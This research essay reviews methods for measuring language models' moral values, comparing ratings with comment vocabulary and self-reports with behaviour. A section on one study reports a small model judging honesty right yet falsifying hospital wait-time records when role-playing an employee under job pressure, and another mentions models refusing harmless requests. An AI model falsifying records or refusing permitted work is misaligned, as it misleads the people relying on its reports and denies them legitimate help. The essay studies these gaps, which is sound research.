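Suppose a model rates disloyalty severely but rarely mentions loyalty in its comments. The model may have no settled view of loyalty, one of the two measures may be misleading, or the rating and the comment may answer different questions. If the ratings and comments match, both may reflect the model's values, or only a way of responding that it learned in training. Researchers have defended versions of all these readings, often citing the same findings.

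### Divergence and stable values

The most sceptical argument is that models have no stable values, because a model with stable values would prioritise the same concerns however it was asked, and models' priorities change with the form of the question.

MINT Lab's literature summary, *Language Model Moral Competence*, comes close to this position. Samway and colleagues found that models shift toward consequentialist reasons after a choice, and the summary interprets this as a sign that models have no stable ethical framework and fit their justifications to the task. The shift alone doesn't establish that interpretation, because a model could have a steady preference for saving more lives and mention it more often when it has to defend a choice.

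The premise about stable values is also too strong when applied to people. How they use words about loyalty and authority is a poor guide to how much they care about either, yet nobody concludes that they have no values. A sceptic can reply that a mismatch is harder to dismiss when a model is commenting on an act it has just rated, but an unreliable vocabulary measure could still explain the mismatch.

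Instability within a single measure is better evidence for the sceptic. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected models' answers to political questions for a bias toward certain answer positions, and the corrected answers were uniformly random. The same review describes Kovač and colleagues' milder view that models' traits adapt to the context. For example, a model might reliably stress obedience when a parent asks about a daughter's curfew and independence when the daughter asks. Its priorities would be predictable, but no single profile could describe them.

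### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

A model that weighs moral concerns against each other should at least be able to rank them. If it judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disobedience, it should also judge cruelty worse than disobedience. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests whether models' choices have this property, called transitivity.

The researchers showed five models pairs of moral foundations vignettes and asked which act was morally worse. They split care into physical and emotional care, which gave seven principles and 21 possible pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. The researchers recorded the probabilities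 of the answers "1" and "2" instead of sampling an answer.

They then applied three standards. Under the most lenient one, a set passes if some ranking of the seven principles predicts the more probable answer for every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets passed. The strict version requires a probability of at least 90 percent for each of those answers. Only eight sets met it, six of them from GPT-5.2. The remaining standard allows a model to switch between several rankings, and 13 sets passed. (A set can fail this one and still pass the lenient one. If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, every ranking it uses must put x above z, so it should never waver between x and z.)

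The researchers conclude that the models' choices have only partial and unstable structure. However, 36 of the 60 sets of choices formed a ranking, which seems to indicate more structure than that. If a model chose by flipping a coin, its 21 choices would form a ranking in only about one set in 416.

The rankings depend on which scene comes first. Swapping the two scenes changed the ranking, or changed which choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical care dropped from first place to sixth. The two published rankings for that set order 18 of the 21 pairs differently, so Grok must have favored the same position before and after the swap in those pairs. Such a bias can even create a ranking. If the principles always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first scene will produce a perfect ranking in that sequence. The comparison with coin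 flips therefore makes the models look more principled than they may be.

Averaging can hide all this. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, much as in people. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example with three principles shows how this can happen:

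| Probability that the model judges | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| care violation worse than fairness violation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| fairness violation worse than loyalty violation | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| care violation worse than loyalty violation | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Ranking** | none, since the choices form a circle | care, loyalty, fairness | care, fairness, loyalty |

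The averaged ranking may well describe a real tendency, but it's a poor guide to what a model will say about a particular pair. The researchers call the ranking an artifact. However, averaging over both orders is meant to cancel a bias toward one position, and four models from different companies would be unlikely to end up with nearly the same ranking by accident. The similarity could still come from the scenes themselves. People had rated the physical care scenes as worse than the loyalty scenes at every level of severity, so the models may have responded to how bad the acts were and not to the kind of principle involved.

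Rating profiles and vocabulary profiles are averages, so even if a model's moral foundations fall in the same order in both, that order may not appear in any smaller batch of its answers. Ratings also can't show that a model lacks a consistent ranking of acts, because any set of numbers can be sorted from high to low. Only direct comparisons between acts can show that its judgments are circular, as when it judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

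### The case for ratings

Supporters of ratings can argue that a measure of values should allow comparisons between models and with people. Ratings on an established test allow this because every model and person answers the same items on the same scale, while results from free text depend on its length, its style and how it is scored. Abdulhai and colleagues relied on this advantage when they compared models' questionnaire scores with those of political groups. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* also says that established tests make assessment simple and standardized, although it raises serious reservations about using them with models.

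The main reservation is that a question may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. Psychologists know this problem from cross-cultural research, where a questionnaire written in one country may miss what matters in another. The review cites several studies in which models' answers did not group into the personality traits or values that the tests measure in people. If a model's answers to the items for a trait don't group together, comparing its average score on them with a human average is misleading, however standardized the test.

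A questionnaire written for models might work better than one based on human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this idea with 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits with high reliability (alpha of at least 0.93). Contreras then collected 2,500 free responses to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

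The models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with those ratings, averaging 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed some sign of a match, at 0.40, and even that correlation could have been due to chance. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low average, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more. Contreras concludes that what models say about themselves is largely disconnected from what they do. The traits were not moral ones, but the study shows that a test can be standardized, reliable and designed for models and still fail to predict their behaviour.

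Supporters of vignette ratings can reasonably reply that a model rating the curfew scene 3 is judging an act, not describing itself, and that users do ask models to judge acts. Contreras's result counts more heavily against the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, where a model reports how relevant it finds suffering or loyalty in general. Vignette ratings may therefore be the best measure of how severely a model judges short scenes, but it would take separate evidence to show that they reveal anything about its advice.

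### The case for prose

The argument for measuring values in prose is that a measure should sample what people get from a model, which is mostly text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* names Ren and colleagues among those who want to measure values in realistic interactions. It also reports that Ye and colleagues found free answers fit Schwartz's theory of values better than self-ratings did, but still imperfectly.

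Research on moral skill also supports this argument. According to MINT Lab, Kilov and colleagues found that models mostly did better than non-expert people on standard ethical cases. But several models did significantly worse than people on new cases that the researchers wrote to mix morally relevant facts with irrelevant details. MINT Lab's interpretation is that standard cases point out much of what matters, so the model doesn't have to work it out. A one-sentence vignette is an extreme example, because it contains little besides the violation. A parent's message about the missing car might also mention the weather, a school exam and an argument from the week before, and the model has to decide which of these to discuss.

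But the argument applies only to prose that resembles ordinary use, and a one-sentence comment below a rating is as much a product of the test as the rating. It is also unclear whose reading of the text should count. In one example from the review, a reply says that wealthy people aren't necessarily greedy and may care about the greater good. Annotators labeled it as expressing power, one of Schwartz's values, because it is about wealth and society. But the people who felt that the reply matched their own views tended to value conformity, not power. A score for "power" could therefore accurately reflect the reply's topic but not the values of the people it appeals to.

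Researchers can answer the first objection by using replies to ordinary requests, and the second by stating whether they measured what a text is about or who agrees with it. Both steps make prose a better measure of what users read, but they also make it harder to compare models with people unless people answer the same requests.

### A perfect score and a complaint about parking

Perhaps neither measure is better, since a rating gives an overall verdict while an explanation gives only what seemed worth mentioning. People can take everything into account in a verdict and then mention only what stands out, without contradicting themselves. Ratings and explanations should therefore sometimes diverge, and the difference is informative.

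Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, defend this view with survey responses from about 10,000 baseball fans. One fan rated a visit to the ballpark 10 out of 10, then explained that everything was great but that parking had cost $40, which was a "rip off". GPT-4.1 predicted a 5 from the text alone. Hong and colleagues argue that the 10 rated the whole day, perhaps including years of affection for the team, while the text described what stood out most. The fan gave the explanation directly after the rating, so they had no time to forget the day or change their mind.

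The fan is a good illustration but not typical. Two-thirds of GPT-4.1's guesses were within one point of the fan's rating, and the two correlated at 0.82, so most explanations reflected the verdict. On average, the guesses were about one point too low. The researchers see this as a real difference between salience and verdict, but they concede that people with a complaint may be more likely to write and that GPT-4.1 may give negative words too much weight.

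GPT-4.1 may also have avoided the ends of the scale, an effect the researchers say they can't fully separate from salience. Its guesses were 1.6 points too low for fans who gave a 7 or 8, but 1.2 points too high for the unhappiest fans, who gave 0 to 2. If the only cause were that complaints stand out more than pleasures, the guesses for the unhappiest fans shouldn't have been too high. A tendency to guess near the middle would explain both errors. The researchers also work for the company whose software they used, which gives them an interest in the idea that text contains information that ratings miss.

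Oliver and colleagues apply similar reasoning to models when they say that we should expect abstract and concrete moral answers to differ. But the fan had a whole day to sum up, while the curfew vignette is a single sentence. If a model rates the girl's behaviour 4 and mentions only the danger of a crash, the scene contains little else that could have affected the rating, apart from the disobedience. Another difficulty is that this argument can excuse any mismatch.

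A researcher could test the salience explanation by asking the model, after its first comment, to list everything that made the act wrong and divide 100 points among the items. If disobedience gets 60 points, the model left it out of the comment because the danger was more worth mentioning. If it gets 5, salience is a poor explanation. The model might still invent the points to suit its earlier answer, so it would be better to ask for them in a fresh conversation.

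### Agreement and its causes

When the two measures agree, researchers may infer that both are valid. This inference assumes that the measures are independent and that the trait itself is the best explanation for their agreement. Readers could draw the same conclusion from Kirgis's remark that the moral language of models' comments resembles the map of their ratings, although he doesn't draw it explicitly.

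Psychologists and economists accept such a match as evidence and call it convergent validity. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) apply the idea to language models. Economists in their field ask people what they would pay for goods with no market price, so they too have to judge answers without knowing the right one. Alexander and Kling had six models advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy that would raise its taxes by $20 to $3,000 a year.

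Two formulas for estimating the policy's value mostly led to the same conclusions, but Alexander and Kling call this a weak test because both formulas used the same votes. The models' answers were less consistent when the question changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the first round, even when a household with an income of $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. When the researchers instead asked for the highest acceptable tax and raised the income to $100,000, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Comparing a rating with a comment from the same response is more like comparing the two formulas than changing the question, because the comment follows from the number.

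Answers to separate prompts may still not be independent, because the same training can shape both. Contreras found a possible case of this with responsiveness, one of the five traits, which is roughly how engaged and adaptable a model is. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with other language models' ratings of their free responses, but only 0.18 with people's ratings of such responses. The length and formatting of the responses did not explain this. A shared idea among models of what a good assistant sounds like might, although the difference between the two correlations was only just significant and a simpler explanation remains possible. If a shared idea is the cause, researchers who use a language model to code moral comments could find agreement with the ratings that human coders wouldn't find.

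One can reply that a shared cause isn't necessarily a flaw. If safety training makes a model rate harm severely, write about harm in its comments and warn users about harm in its advice, then a test meant to predict the advice should detect that tendency. The objection succeeds only if training affects the test answers but not the advice. Alexander and Kling stress that consistent answers needn't be correct, and that a model could pass their tests with a memorized rule of thumb. To tell a broad tendency from a habit limited to the test, researchers need to look at what the model does outside the test.

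### Predicting what a model does

When a model's ratings and written reasoning disagree, researchers could also test which better predicts the model's advice or choices in new situations. The better predictor is the better measure for that purpose. Economists use the same standard when they compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay.

Results for self-descriptions in general are mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of statements about four traits with their behaviour in matching situations. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher ratings went with less of the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lists some studies in which stated values predicted behaviour in specific settings and others that found persistent gaps. It found that leading models have become better at predicting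 how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies are their own. A fair test of a model's moral profile would therefore use the average behaviour of other models as a baseline. If that average predicts the model's choices as well as its own profile does, the profile contains no useful information specific to that model.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines a closer link, between a model's judgment of a situation and its choice in it. Each of the 248 scenarios in the main test has a moral norm and a reason to violate it. In one, Dana works in a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including hers. She can report 38 minutes, adjust the records and report 29, or ask for more time.

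In one call, the model reads about Dana in the third person, reasons about which option is right and chooses one. In a separate call, it is told it is Dana and replies with only a letter. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged the honest report to be right, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

Each scenario also has a version without the pressure, in which ordinary details replace the bonus and the threatened jobs. On the scenarios selected for the main analysis, OLMo-3 mostly chose an option it had judged wrong in 19 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent without the pressure. The interval for the difference extends down to zero. A more sensitive measure uses the probability p that the model gives to the violating option:

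effect of pressure = (p when acting − p when judging) − (the same difference without pressure)

For OLMo-3, the probabilities were 0.44 and 0.26 with pressure, and 0.28 and 0.16 without it. The effect, calculated from the unrounded probabilities, was 0.054, with a 95 percent interval from 0.021 to 0.086.

"One in five" is not how often the model contradicts itself in general, because Reblitz-Richardson selected these scenarios partly for how often OLMo-3 chose the violation. On a wider set of 586 scenarios, not selected in this way and with letter-only answers for both acting and judging, the effects were much smaller:

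| Model | Effect of pressure, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |

The test could have detected larger effects, since an outright instruction to violate the norm raised the probability by 50 to 62 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from later training. Reblitz-Richardson infers that this training determines whether a model acts on its own judgment. The inference is sound for this pair, though the study can't show which part of the training matters.

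Some scenarios pit favoring one's own group against treating everyone fairly, which is close to a conflict between loyalty and fairness. OLMo-3's effect in these scenarios was 0.12, but the result is shaky. By the simpler count, OLMo-3 had no contradictions in the 11 scenarios written by Claude and five in the 13 written by GPT.

Reasoning before acting brought the choices closer to the models' judgments. Compared with a neutral summary of the situation, it lowered the probability of the violation by 35 percentage points for Llama-3.1 and by about 8 for OLMo-3, whose reasoning was usually cut off. In another set of scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm an absent person, GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 54 percent of cases without reasoning but only 25 percent with it. In terms of moral foundations theory, this looks like a shift from care toward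 authority. If so, a profile based on immediate answers could misrepresent how the model weighs these two foundations when it reasons first.

The models were small, and their "actions" were letters chosen from a menu. The study also compares judgments with choices, not ratings with vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether ratings or vocabulary better predict a model's choices. It does show that a model's verdict on a specific situation can differ from its choice in that situation. An average over a hundred unrelated vignettes is likely to be an even weaker guide to what the model will choose.

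No study appears to have compared ratings and vocabulary as predictors of behaviour. Researchers could collect both for the loyalty and fairness vignettes, then give the same models new decisions, such as whether to assign a scarce job to a friend or to a better-qualified stranger. They could then test whether ratings and vocabulary scores together predict the decisions better than ratings alone, using models that were not used to fit the formula. It would make sense to test choices and written advice separately, because ratings might be better at predicting choices and vocabulary better at predicting advice.

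### What to report

Until such results exist, a report of a model's moral profile should give both measures and enough detail for readers to see how far each one can be trusted. The entries in this table are invented:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Ratings | 101 vignettes, ten calls each; compared with people, +0.2 for care and −0.4 for loyalty |
| Vocabulary | Two human coders; 58% of comments mention care and 9% mention loyalty; kappa 0.71 and 0.42 |
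| Prompt order | Rating first, then comment; hidden reasoning on; 30 vignettes repeated with the comment first |
| Level of agreement | Within this model only: rank correlation of 0.6 across five foundations, not distinguishable from chance |
| Reliability | Reversing the scale moves no average by more than 0.1; two halves of the vignettes give different orders for authority and sanctity |
| Model version | Full dated name, dates of all calls, language, temperature and system prompt |

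With these entries, a reader could rely on the low loyalty rating but not on the order of authority and sanctity. The share of comments that mention loyalty would also be unreliable because the kappa is low.

Researchers who report prompt order should cover hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. When they report agreement, they should state whether they compared individual answers, moral foundations within one model, or different models. They should not call a model's comment the reason for its rating unless they tested the comment's faithfulness.

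*Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes a review in which Löhn and colleagues found that the 25 studies they examined often overlooked requirements such as reliability, validity and keeping test items out of the training data. Vaugrante and colleagues, also cited there, recommend recording model versions and the dates of experiments. Dates matter because the same name may refer to different models at different times. Alexander and Kling could access their two newest models only under undated names, and they ran some of the questions a week after the others, so they warn that some of their comparisons may involve two different models with the same name.
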